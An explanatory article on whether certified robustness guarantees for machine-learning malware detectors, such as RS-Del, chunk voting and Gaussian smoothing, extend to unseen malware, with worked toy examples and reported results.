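# Can malware detectors be guaranteed to resist evasion by malware they have never seen?

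## What a robustness certificate promises and what counts as a new sample

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal data, lock files for ransom or spy on a user. Antivirus products can recognise known malware by its signature, a fingerprint of a file that analysts have already examined. For files that nobody has examined, they need a malware detector, a trained model that labels a program malicious or benign, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. There are many such files. In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) counted about 4.7 million "net new malware file blocks" a day.

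Evasion means changing a malicious program so that a detector labels it benign while the program still does its harm. Trained models are vulnerable to it, so some researchers have looked for defences that come with a proof. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a guarantee that holds with high probability, that a detector's label stays the same for every change in a stated set. Researchers usually compute certificates around particular test files. They have never tested most of the files that endanger users, and it is far from obvious that a guarantee about the tested files implies much about the others.

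### How a static detector reads a program

A static detector judges a program without running it, whereas a dynamic one watches the program run in a closed environment. Research on certificates has concentrated on static detectors for Windows programs. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 such detectors, describes the layout of the files they read. A Windows program file starts with headers, which the operating system needs to load it. A table then gives the location of the file's sections, which hold the compiled code, images, initial values and so on. Some files also end with an overlay, extra bytes that the loader ignores. A detector may well read those bytes even though they don't affect what the program does.

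Feature-based detectors first turn the file into a fixed list of measurements. The best-known list, EMBER, covers general file information, header metadata, section properties, the functions the program imports and exports, and statistics about its bytes and text strings. *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs, each represented by 2,381 numbers. End-to-end detectors skip this step. A neural network such as MalConv takes the raw bytes and learns which patterns matter. Ponte and colleagues generally set the threshold for flagging a file as malicious so that 1% of benign files raise a false alarm.

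The lists of measurements make up the feature space, and the programs themselves make up the problem space. Every program has a list, but many lists correspond to no working program. A certificate proved in the feature space covers lists of numbers, but an attacker has to deliver a program that runs.

### Why malware need not stay close to the original

Much of the theory of certificates comes from image recognition, where an attacker wants a picture that looks unchanged to a person but fools the classifier. It is therefore reasonable to study small numerical changes to the pixels. A malware author doesn't need the file to look unchanged, and can pad it, rearrange it or rewrite half of it as long as it still works. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) criticizes most methods with guarantees for assuming a small perturbation, when the real constraint on the attacker is the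 limited set of transformations that keep a program working. Ponte and colleagues ran attacks ranging from negligible alterations to the injection of whole megabytes.

A more basic problem with using numerical distance for files is that adding 0.07 to a byte gives something that is no longer a byte, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del*. And if an attacker inserts one byte at the front of a file, every later byte moves along by one place, so a position-by-position comparison treats two nearly identical files as very different. *RS-Del* instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

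Feature-based detectors have a similar problem. Robinette and colleagues concede that shifting a yes/no feature, such as the presence of a debug section, by a small fraction has no meaning for the original file. The more recent *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and Asmitha, 2026) also gives a certificate that holds within a radius in feature space. Turning that into a guarantee about programs requires showing how far a real edit can move the features.

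### Local robustness, certified radius and certified accuracy

Let *f* be a detector, *x* a file, and N(*x*) the set of files that an attacker could reach from *x* by the changes under consideration. This set expresses the threat model, the assumption about what the attacker can do. The detector is locally robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in N(*x*).

N(*x*) is often everything within some distance *r* of *x*. The certified radius of *x* is the largest *r* for which the certificate holds. Certification methods tend to be conservative, so the label may be stable beyond the certified radius. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the certifier returns either a certificate that the label is constant or no answer.

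A toy detector makes this concrete. Suppose that it takes two measurements from a program: *s*, the number of suspicious system functions that the program imports, and *t*, the number of text strings typical of commercial software. The score is 2*s* − *t*, and the label is "malicious" at 3 or above. Let the distance between two programs be the total change in the two counts. One unit of change then moves the score by at most 2. A program with a score of 8 keeps its label through any two units of change, because its score cannot fall below 4, but three units can bring it down to 2. Its certified radius is therefore 2. The same arithmetic gives the radius of each file in a test set of five:

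| File | Truth | (*s*, *t*) | Score | Label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | (5, 2) | 8 | malicious | 2 |
| B | malicious | (3, 2) | 4 | malicious | 0 |
| C | malicious | (1, 4) | −2 | benign | 2 |
| D | benign | (0, 5) | −5 | benign | 3 |
| E | benign | (1, 1) | 1 | benign | 0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector both labels correctly and has a certificate for at a stated radius. At radius 0 this is ordinary accuracy, which is 80% here because the detector labels four of the five files correctly. At radius 1 or 2 only A and D qualify, which gives 40%, and at radius 3 only D does. File C never counts because the detector mislabels it. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes for a detector they built on MalConv.

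The toy example also shows that a radius doesn't measure how hard a change is for the attacker. If the attacker adds six commercial-looking strings that the program never uses, A moves to (5, 8), its score falls to 2 and it passes as benign. The certificate is still correct, because A moved six units and the radius is only two. Yet adding unused strings is about the easiest change available, while some changes inside the radius, such as removing two imported functions, might stop the program from working.

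Huang and colleagues reasonably defend edit distance by arguing that many attacks make small local edits repeatedly, so the distance grows with the attacker's effort. That seems right for those attacks, but it is much less convincing for an attack that injects a megabyte of material at once, which is roughly eight thousand times their certified radius of 128 bytes.

### Three kinds of unseen file

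People use "unseen malware" for several quite different things, and the prospects for a guarantee depend on which of them is meant.

- **Fresh draw:** an unseen file from the same distribution as the test files. If a laboratory collects ten thousand programs in March and picks half of them at random for testing, the other half are fresh draws.
- **Variant:** an unseen file that someone makes by altering an existing program.
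- **Shifted sample:** an unseen file from a distribution that differs from the test distribution. The difference can come from drift, meaning change over time in the programs that a detector meets, or from an attacker who deliberately picks something unusual.

Ordinary certificates cover some unseen files. A's certificate covers any variant of A within two units, even one that nobody has built. But a variant of a program outside the test set isn't covered, because nobody has certified the original program. The categories can also overlap, since a variant that has been rewritten enough may not resemble anything in the test set and so also count as a shifted sample.

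AI tools are making new malware cheaper to produce, but it is less clear how much more of it reaches victims. Kaspersky said in a briefing that language models cut the time and cost of developing and adapting malicious tools (Gadget, *AI advances malware threat*, 2026). However, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) found that only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had turned up on machines protected by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Britain's cyber agency has since seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks of all kinds, according to a November report (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

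A shifted sample can look like the script described in SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), which the security firm Huntress recovered from a break-in on June 3. The intruder had generated it with AI to map the victim's network. Because the script was a one-off, no signature for it existed. It would not have had a certificate either, and it might not have resembled any certified file.

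### Three forms of guarantee

Guarantees about detectors also differ in what they quantify over. In the table, *x*ᵢ stands for a tested file, D for a distribution of files, and φ for some property of the detector's behaviour.

| Form of guarantee | Statement | Unseen files within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| For every change to each tested file | *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) for every *x*′ in N(*x*ᵢ) | Variants of the certified files, within the stated changes |
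| With high probability over a distribution | A file drawn from D has the property with probability at least 1 − ε | Fresh draws from D, taken as a group |
| For every input | φ(*x*) for all *x*, or φ(*x*, *x*′) for all pairs | All files, but only as far as φ goes |

Huang and colleagues' certificates hold with "high probability", 1 − α, but this probability reflects only the random sampling of altered copies used to examine a single file, not which files turn up. Their guarantee therefore belongs in the first row of the table. Even if α were one in a billion, we could not infer from it what fraction of next month's malware will have a stable label. A guarantee about that fraction would need a probability defined over the drawing of files.

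No useful detector can be locally robust at every possible input, so a property that holds for every input, as in the last row, has to take a different form. Suppose file A in the toy example is changed into file D one unit at a time. The label is malicious at the start and benign at the end, so it flips at some step, and the file just before the flip has a radius of 0.

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) define several global robustness properties and train classifiers that provably have them. One is monotonicity, which means that the score never falls when a chosen feature rises and all the others stay fixed. The toy detector is monotonic in *s*, because each extra suspicious import adds 2 to any program's score, but it is not monotonic in *t*, which is the weakness A's author exploited.

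### A stable label can still be wrong

Definitions of local robustness differ on whether the detector's label must be correct. Huang and colleagues require only that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), while Robinette and colleagues require that both equal *y*, the true label. The stricter definition requires no extra work on a test set, because analysts have already labeled each file. For a file that has just arrived, *y* is unknown, so a certificate can establish that the detector's label is stable but cannot by itself establish that it is right.

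File C shows that stability doesn't help when the detector's label is wrong. C is malicious, but the detector labels it benign with a certified radius of 2. The certificate therefore guarantees that the detector will keep missing C after any change of up to two units. An attacker has no need to change C, because the detector already misses it. A larger radius would not correct the error, and neither does the toy detector's monotonicity in *s*, which holds everywhere, including at C.

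A detector can therefore fail in two ways. An attacker can edit a program that the detector catches, like A, until it passes. Certificates address this failure, but only for edits within their radius. Someone can also write a new program that the detector misses from the start, like C. A method that makes labels more stable may do nothing about this second failure, and high certified accuracy is reassuring about it only if the new programs resemble the test files.

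Chen and colleagues criticize local robustness mainly for this dependence on the test set. Researchers measure the share of test files at which the property holds, and this measurement is informative if the files that arrive after deployment follow the same distribution. In malware detection they often do not, and an adversary may be able to choose novel samples outside the test distribution at which the property fails. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on Twitter spam and on websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, so they did not measure this problem for executable programs, but their argument does not depend on the type of file.

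In the toy example, suppose that A, B and C each make up a third of the malware in circulation at the time of testing. The detector catches two thirds of it, and one third is certified as malicious at radius 1. If malware authors then move towards programs like C, until these make up eight in ten and A and B one in ten each, the detector catches only a fifth, and the share certified as malicious falls to a tenth. Every certificate already issued is still correct, but the test results no longer describe the malware in circulation. If the change came from ordinary drift, the defender could at least test again on newer files and get an accurate, lower figure. An attacker who can try programs against the detector in private is harder to deal with, because they can discard every A and B and release only the Cs.

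## How a certificate is computed for a single program

A certificate for one file has to cover every change in the stated set, which is usually far too large to check one change at a time. Huang and colleagues estimate that certifying a file against 128 byte edits by brute force would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the detector. Reachability analysis avoids this by computing bounds on a neural network's output over the whole set at once. Smoothing instead labels a file by majority vote over many altered or partial copies of it, and the certificate comes from a limit on how many votes an attacker can change.

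### Reachability analysis

In 2024, Robinette and colleagues applied two general-purpose verification tools, NNV and nnenum, to small malware classifiers. Such a tool needs a trained network, the feature vector of one file and a perturbation size ε. The vector and ε define a box, in which every feature may move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others. The tool has to establish whether the network gives the correct label everywhere in the box. With NNV, the procedure runs as follows:

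1. Draw 500 random points from the box and classify them. If any of them gets the wrong label, the network is not robust at this file, and the procedure stops. This step is called falsification.
2. Otherwise, push the whole box through the network layer by layer, and compute a set that is certain to contain every possible output. This is an over-approximation, because the computed set may be larger than the true one. If all of it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the file gets a certificate.
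3. If the set crosses the boundary, repeat the computation with a tighter and slower approximation. If the new set also crosses, the answer is "unknown".

Even if 500 random points all get the right label, the box contains infinitely many others, so only the over-approximation can prove that the label holds throughout the box. "Unknown" can mean that the random search missed a real counterexample, or that the label is stable but the approximation was too loose to show it.

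A small example shows how the second case arises. Suppose that over the permitted changes some internal quantity *u* ranges from −1 to 1, that two units in the next layer both compute max(0, *u*), and that the final score is 0.6 plus the first unit minus the second. The two units always cancel, so the score is always 0.6 and, with a threshold of 0, the label never changes. A crude analysis that tracks only the range of each unit puts both between 0 and 1, and therefore the score between −0.4 and 1.6. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the answer is "unknown". A finer analysis might also record that neither unit can exceed the straight line (*u* + 1)/2. The two units can then differ by at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1 and the file is certified.

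Robinette and colleagues trained three networks on the BODMAS features: one with no hidden layer, one with 4 hidden units and one with 16. All three were about 99% accurate. They tried to certify 100 randomly chosen test files. The features have very different scales, so ε is a percentage of each feature's range. The table lists how many files NNV and nnenum certified, in that order, when all 2,381 features may change.

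| Hidden units | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94 / 94 | 61 / 61 | 19 / 19 |
| 4 | 99 / 99 | 69 / 73 | 26 / 31 |
| 16 | 100 / 100 | 65 / 71 | 27 / 34 |

The share of files certified for the smallest network falls from 94% to 19% as the permitted change grows from a ten-thousandth of each feature's range to a thousandth. This network has no hidden layer, so there is nothing to approximate, and nnenum and NNV agree at every size of change. Presumably, each of the 81 files left uncertified at a thousandth has a permitted change that alters its label. On the 16-unit network, nnenum certifies 34 files at the largest ε and NNV certifies 27. The network and files are the same, so the difference comes from the analysis.

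The smallest network kept its certificate on 96% of the files at ε = 0.1% when the attacker could change only the discrete and continuous features. This result reflects a weaker attacker, not a more robust network. The breakdown of feature types lists 5 continuous features and 34 discrete ones with a large range, so the attacker seems to have been left with 39 of the 2,381 features. The result doesn't show whether any real edit would change only those features. Also, only 43% of the sampled files were malicious, and certificates for the benign ones are of limited interest because few attackers want their programs to be mistaken for malware.

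The same study certified image classifiers on Malimg, a collection of 9,339 malware files converted to images, with each byte as a grey pixel. The networks classify each image into one of 25 malware families. Every image is malware, so a certificate shows only that the family label is stable, not that a detector could tell the program from a benign one. Robinette and colleagues tested 125 images, five from each family. When pixels could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, NNV certified 83% of the images for the linear network. But it certified none of the five images from Autorun.K or the five from Swizzor.gen!I for any of the three networks. Skintrim.N had the fewest training images of any family, yet all five of its test images were certified for every network, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the zeros. Since a certificate here requires the correct label, some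 of the zeros may reflect misclassified images.

Computation time rises steeply with the size of the network. NNV took less than a second per image for the linear Malimg model, but an average of 710 seconds at 3/255 for the largest convolutional one, which was still small by the standards of current detectors.

Verification tools have developed since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports results on a benchmark named Malbeware, where only one tool could solve some of the cases, taking 16 or 17 seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), several tools could prove the same case robust, in times from about a third of a second to more than a minute. The cases may differ in difficulty between the two years, so these results aren't a clean measure of progress. *NNV3* (2026),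 which describes a new version of NNV, adds a benchmark for feature-based detectors. The changes this benchmark permits imitate real edits, such as appending benign bytes.

### Randomized deletion

Reachability analysis requires access to the network's weights. RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the labels that the base detector returns, and it works on raw bytes. For a file *x* the procedure is:

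1. Make a copy of *x* by deleting each byte independently with probability *p* and closing up the gaps.
2. Repeat this many times, and let the base detector label every copy. The majority label becomes the label of the file.
3. Make a second, independent batch of copies, and count the votes for that label. From the count, compute a lower bound μ on the true vote share that holds with probability 1 − α.
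4. If μ fails to clear the decision threshold ν, which is normally 0.5, abstain. Otherwise compute the certified radius from μ, ν and *p*.

The whole procedure takes roughly a thousand queries. The deletion rates are high. At *p* = 0.995, a 250,000-byte file shrinks to about 1,250 bytes. An ordinary detector classifies such fragments poorly, so Huang and colleagues trained the base detector on them.

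The usual proof technique for smoothing is intractable for edit distance, and Huang and colleagues built theirs around the longest common subsequence instead. This is the longest string of bytes that deletion alone can produce from both of two files. Suppose that an attacker overwrites *r* bytes of *x* to make *x*′. The untouched bytes are common to both files. If the random deletion happens to remove all *r* overwritten positions, a copy of *x* and the corresponding copy of *x*′ are identical, and the base detector has to give them the same label. This happens with probability *p*ʳ. Otherwise the copies may differ, and the proof assumes the worst, namely that all those copies of *x* voted malicious and all those copies of *x*′ vote benign. Even then the malicious vote share can fall by no more than 1 − *p*ʳ, so

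vote share for *x*′ ≥ μ − 1 + *p*ʳ.

The label survives if the right-hand side is at least ν, which means *p*ʳ ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log *p* is negative, gives the certified radius:

*r*\* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log *p*⌋.

Overwriting turns out to be the attacker's best use of *r* edits, so the formula holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

With *p* = 0.995, ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, log 0.6 / log 0.995 is 101.9, so the certificate covers 101 bytes. As μ approaches 1, the result approaches log 0.5 / log 0.995, or 138.3. At this deletion rate, then, no file can get a certificate for more than 138 bytes, even if the vote is unanimous. The radius is larger if the attacker can only insert bytes. With probability *p*ʳ, the deletion removes all *r* inserted bytes and leaves a copy of *x* with only the usual random deletions, so the vote share stays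 at or above *p*ʳμ. This raises the radius from 101 to 117 bytes, but the ceiling remains 138.

Huang and colleagues tested a range of deletion rates on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs on which the unsmoothed detector was 98.9% accurate. The last column of the table gives the ceiling from the formula with ν = 0.5.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
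|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at the ceiling or within a few bytes of it at every rate, so at least half of the files already get a nearly unanimous vote, and a better base detector could hardly enlarge their certificates. The certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes comes from the 99.5% row, because the ceiling is below 128 at lower rates and the detector labels too few files correctly at 99.9%. A 128-byte certificate at that 99.5% rate requires at least 97.4% of a file's copies to vote for the same label.

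Larger certificates with an ordinary majority vote therefore require more deletion. When the detector keeps only a small share of the bytes, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.69 bytes divided by that share. To certify edits of up to 1% of a file, the base detector would have to classify the file from about 69 bytes, whatever the file's length. Sleipnir2 may also be an easy case. On VTFeed, a collection from the file-scanning service VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, where the median radius was 68 bytes.

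A defender can also lower the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file, which makes the malicious label more stable and the benign label less so. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes this way, at the same accuracy. By the formula, that radius corresponds to flagging a file when only about one copy in twenty votes malicious. This seems like a good trade for malware detection, even though a benign label could then be certified for about ten bytes at most.

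An attacker could defeat most of the rules in a commercial YARA set, hand-written patterns that many antivirus analysts use, with edits of 128 bytes. When Huang and colleagues ran the set on files from VTFeed, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. But four of the six published attacks that they ran against RS-Del made changes well beyond any radius they could certify. RS-Del still resisted four of the six better than the alternatives did in these tests, though that resistance isn't guaranteed.

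A successor, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the input. In the simplest version, the rate is 1 − *k*/*L* for an input of length *L*, with a floor for short inputs, so that about *k* elements survive however long the input is. A long input then gets a larger certificate, and a short one keeps enough material to classify. The proof is harder because an attacker who lengthens the input also changes the deletion rate. The shared copies still exist, but some carry relatively more weight in the changed input's vote and others less. The bound must assume the worst case for the defender, in which the original label's votes come from the copies that now carry less weight. On four text datasets, the mean certified radius rose by over 50% on average, while accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points. The method should suit program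 files, which vary greatly in length, but the experiments covered only reviews, email and news, not malware.

### Voting by chunks

Deletion gives small certificates because it protects against edits anywhere in the file. If the attacker's changes are all in one place, a much simpler vote gives much larger certificates. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts the input into non-overlapping windows of equal size. A version of MalConv labels each window separately, and the majority label wins, with ties going to malicious. The method uses no randomness and the detector can check every window, so the certificate is exact, with no failure probability α.

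Let *w* be the window size, and suppose that the attacker overwrites a contiguous stretch of *b* bytes. The stretch can touch at most

Δ = ⌈*b*/*w*⌉ + 1

windows, where the extra one allows for a stretch that straddles a boundary. Let *n*ₘ and *n*ᵦ be the numbers of malicious and benign votes. In the worst case, every window that the attacker touches had voted malicious and now votes benign. Each such switch takes one vote from the malicious side and adds one to the benign side, so it reduces the margin by two. The malicious label is certain to survive if *n*ₘ − Δ ≥ *n*ᵦ + Δ, or

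*n*ₘ ≥ *n*ᵦ + 2Δ.

Saha and colleagues used an input length of 2 MB and between 4 and 24 windows. The certified accuracies below are for Δ = 2, the smallest value the formula allows, which covers any stretch up to one window long. The votes needed are calculated from the condition above.

| Windows | Window size | Malicious votes needed | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 4 | 98.18% | 12.20% |
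| 8 | 256 KB | 6 | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 8 | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 10 | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 12 | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 14 | 90.24% | 53.97% |

With four windows the vote has to be unanimous, which largely explains the 12.2%. A benign file can't be certified in that version, because ties count against it. More windows raise the certified accuracy but lower the ordinary accuracy, because each window is then smaller and less likely to contain enough evidence. The rows are not quite comparable, because the 53.97% holds against changes of up to about 85 KB, whereas the 40.85% holds against changes three times as large.

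These numbers are far larger than 128 bytes, but they apply only when the changes are contiguous. The certificate does not rule out an attacker overturning even a unanimous vote of 24 by overwriting one byte in each of 13 different windows. Saha and colleagues also tested attacks that rewrite code throughout the file. One of these attacks succeeded on 89.5% of the malware against MalConv and on between 1% and 42% against the various versions of DRSM. DRSM's lower rates are encouraging, but the certificate does not guarantee them.

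Insertion is a further difficulty because a block added in the middle of a file changes the contents of every later window. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, address this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size before voting. Each section then starts a new chunk, so a block that the attacker adds between sections, or at the end of one, doesn't change the other sections' chunks. They also use far smaller chunks, from 512 to 4,096 bytes, and let the number of chunks grow with the file.

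Inserted material adds benign votes without removing malicious ones, so each new chunk reduces the margin by only one vote. Gibert and colleagues therefore replace 2Δ with Δ in the condition for insertions. The margin this requires can be one vote too small when the inserted block begins in a chunk that already holds part of the program. That chunk's vote can change from malicious to benign, which reduces the margin by two.

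Suppose a 10,000-byte file with a single section is cut into 20 chunks of 512 bytes, the last only partly full. Seventeen chunks, including the last, vote malicious and 3 vote benign. For overwriting, the margin of 14 allows Δ = 7, which certifies any contiguous stretch of up to 3,072 bytes. For insertion, the published condition allows Δ = 14, or 6,656 bytes. But extending the section by 6,656 bytes fills the last chunk and creates 13 new ones. In the worst case, 16 chunks then vote malicious and 17 benign, so the detector misses the file. Requiring a margin of Δ + 1 fixes the condition and reduces the certificate to 6,144 bytes.

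The error affects only files exactly at the published margin, so the results for a single insertion are probably close to correct. An attack with several insertions could gain one vote from each. The error does not occur when the new material goes into its own sections, or in the certificate for overwriting.

Gibert and colleagues tested their scheme on BODMAS programs of up to 1 MB, with the newest files as the test set. The table shows the results for one of their better detectors, which uses the MalConvGCT network and 1,024-byte chunks. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.46%, compared with 96.71% for the same network without the vote.

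| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Certified accuracy, overwriting | Certified accuracy, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.47% | 96.27% |
| 10% | 93.78% | 95.50% |
| 20% | 89.22% | 94.46% |
| 30% | 80.87% | 92.86% |
| 40% | 65.75% | 89.92% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.50% |
| 90% | not reported | 48.04% |
| 100% | not reported | 0% |

The zeros follow from the method itself. If a file has *N* chunks and all of them vote malicious, overwriting half the file gives 2Δ = *N* + 2, which is more than *N*. Inserting as much material as the file already contains gives Δ = *N* + 1, which is also more than *N*. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can inject a block as large as the program without difficulty, and their detectors did considerably worse when they tested this attack.

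Small chunks also help against scattered changes. A 1 MB file has 2,048 chunks of 512 bytes, so if the vote is unanimous, the attacker must overwrite bytes in more than 1,024 of them. This is a stronger guarantee than RS-Del's 138 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. RS-Del does better on a 50 KB file, which has only 100 chunks. It also covers insertions at any position, including the middle of a section, where padding doesn't help.

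Chunk voting is fast. With MalConv, it took 0.054 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.013 seconds for MalConv alone. In the same experiments, it was much harder to evade than randomized deletion (RS-Del). However, Gibert and colleagues ran RS-Del with a deletion probability of 3%, which they described as the original setting. The original experiments in the table above deleted between 90% and 99.9% of the bytes. At 3%, the radius formula gives zero even for a unanimous vote, so we can learn little from this comparison about RS-Del at its original deletion rates.

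### Gaussian noise and its missing premise

The best-known smoothing certificate comes from image recognition. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, concerns a classifier that adds random noise to its input many times and takes a majority vote. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and it falls independently on every coordinate of the input. If the winning label has a true vote share of at least μ, where μ is above one half, the label stays the same for every input at a Euclidean distance of less than

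*R* = σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. For μ = 0.78 it is about 0.77, so σ = 0.3 gives a radius of 0.23.

The proof compares two overlapping clouds of noisy copies with the same shape, one centred on the original *x* and the other on the changed input *x*′. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out the same comparison. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the base classifier whose vote share for the original label would fall most from the first cloud to the second. That classifier votes for the original label on one side of a plane at right angles to the line from *x* to *x*′. Moving the cloud a distance *d* towards that plane lowers the vote share from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(μ).

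In April 2026, Giri and colleagues applied this formula to EMBER features. They divided the 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To make each copy of a program's features, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. A detector made of decision trees labelled 50 copies. They used the vote to calculate a lower bound on μ, and used that bound to calculate a radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(μ).

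The theorem assumes that every feature receives noise in every copy. In this scheme, each feature is set to zero in 20% of the copies and receives noise in 8%, a tenth of the remaining 80%. In the other 72% it keeps its original value, so if the attacker changes the feature even slightly, no noise hides the change in those copies. The distributions of copies for the original and altered programs then no longer overlap in the way the proof requires.

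A simple base detector shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose the detector votes malicious whenever one particular feature is at most 1, and the feature's value in some malicious file is 0.99. It votes malicious on all the unaltered copies, all the copies with a zero and about half of the noisy ones, or 96% in total. With 48 votes out of 50, the procedure would issue a certified radius of a little over 0.2. But if the attacker raises the feature by just 0.02, to 1.01, the votes on the unaltered copies switch to benign, the malicious share drops to 24%, and the file evades detection. The example is plausible because decision trees consist of such cut-offs.

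Taking more votes would not help. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives a form of the Neyman–Pearson bound that works for any smoothing distribution. Applied to this scheme, the bound allows a unanimous vote to fall to 28% after an arbitrarily small change to a single feature, because only the zeroed and noisy copies overlap with copies of the original. Under these settings, the vote share alone can't support a certificate of any positive radius. Any particular radius that Giri and colleagues report may still be correct, since their trained detector may behave much better than the worst case, but a certificate is meant to hold without that assumption.

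A scheme of this type could be certified by the reasoning behind RS-Del. When a group is set to zero, the original and the changed file produce the same copies if the attacker changed only that group. To guarantee the label against changes to even one group, the scheme would have to set each group to zero in at least half of the copies, instead of a fifth. The certificate would then be measured in altered groups and would not depend on the noise.

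Giri and colleagues also search, for each file, for the largest noise level σ at which the majority is still statistically secure. However, the theorem holds for a classifier that uses the same σ for every file. If σ depends on the file, a changed file may get a different σ and therefore a different classifier, for which the original guarantee need not hold. *AdaptDel* discusses this problem for Gaussian noise and cites earlier work that either derives a new certificate or corrects each certificate to account for those already issued. Checking the votes repeatedly while choosing σ also makes the stated confidence of 99.9% too high, unless the calculation corrects for it.

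The smoothed detector performed well in tests. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a metamorphic engine, a tool that alters a program's code but not its function, and then disturbed 40% of the feature groups in the rewritten files. The smoothed detector caught 99.6% of these files, while the ordinary detector caught 84.1%. However, the disturbance was of the same type as the noise used to train the smoothed detector. Without the disturbance, the ordinary detector caught 99.8% of the rewritten files, so the rewriting alone caused almost no evasion for smoothing to prevent.

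## Certifying a file when it arrives

A scanner can run the same computation on a newly arrived file as on a test file, even if nobody has seen the file before. The certificate requires no assumption about the distribution of incoming files, and it limits which programs an attacker could have modified to produce the file.

### What a benign label and a radius imply

Let *x*₀ be a malicious program and *x*′ the edited version that an attacker submits. Suppose the detector labels *x*′ benign with a certified radius of *r*, which means it also labels every file within *r* of *x*′ benign. If *x*₀ is one of those files, the detector would have missed it without the edit. If the detector catches *x*₀, the attacker's edit must have been larger than *r*.

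The argument applies even if nobody has tested or seen *x*₀. It covers small edits of every program that the current detector catches, whereas a certificate computed in the laboratory covers variants of one tested program. The argument offers no protection if an antivirus company knows *x*₀ only by its signature and the model would label it benign.

The argument also assumes that the distance between *x*₀ and *x*′ is the same in both directions. This is true of edit distance when it counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, but not when the attacker can only insert. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the inverse of insertion is deletion, so the certificate for *x*′ has to cover deletions.

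With RS-Del, this favours the defender. Suppose *x*′ is *x*₀ with *r* bytes inserted. By the same reasoning as for the insertion radius, the malicious vote share for *x*′ is at least *p*ʳ times the share for *x*₀, where *p* is again the deletion probability. If the detector catches *x*₀, the share for *x*₀ is at least 0.5. If *p* = 0.995 and at most 10% of the copies of *x*′ vote malicious, then 0.5 × 0.995ʳ ≤ 0.1, so the attacker must have inserted at least 322 bytes. A certificate computed for *x*₀, with the same 90% majority, covers only 117 inserted bytes. The 138-byte ceiling also no longer applies. With the 4,000 copies and 95% confidence that Huang and colleagues used, a unanimous benign vote would rule out insertions of up to about 1,300 bytes.

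### The reject rule

A defender can choose a distance ε and accept a file only if its benign label has a certificate at radius ε. Then no edit of size ε or less can turn a program that the detector labels malicious into a file that the defender accepts.

To prove this, suppose such an edit turns *x*₀ into *x*′. Since the scanner accepted *x*′, the detector labels every file within ε of *x*′ benign. But *x*₀ is within ε of *x*′, so the detector labels *x*₀ benign, which contradicts the assumption that it labels *x*₀ malicious.

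In the toy example, where the score is 2*s* − *t* and the malicious label starts at 3, file A's author evaded detection by adding six unused strings, which lowered its score to 2. The altered file has a radius of 0, because one more suspicious import would raise its score to 4. With ε = 1, the scanner accepts only files with a score of 0 or less, so it rejects this one. The author has to add eight strings instead of six. The same rule accepts D, rejects the legitimate file E, whose score is 1, and accepts the malicious file C, whose score is −2.

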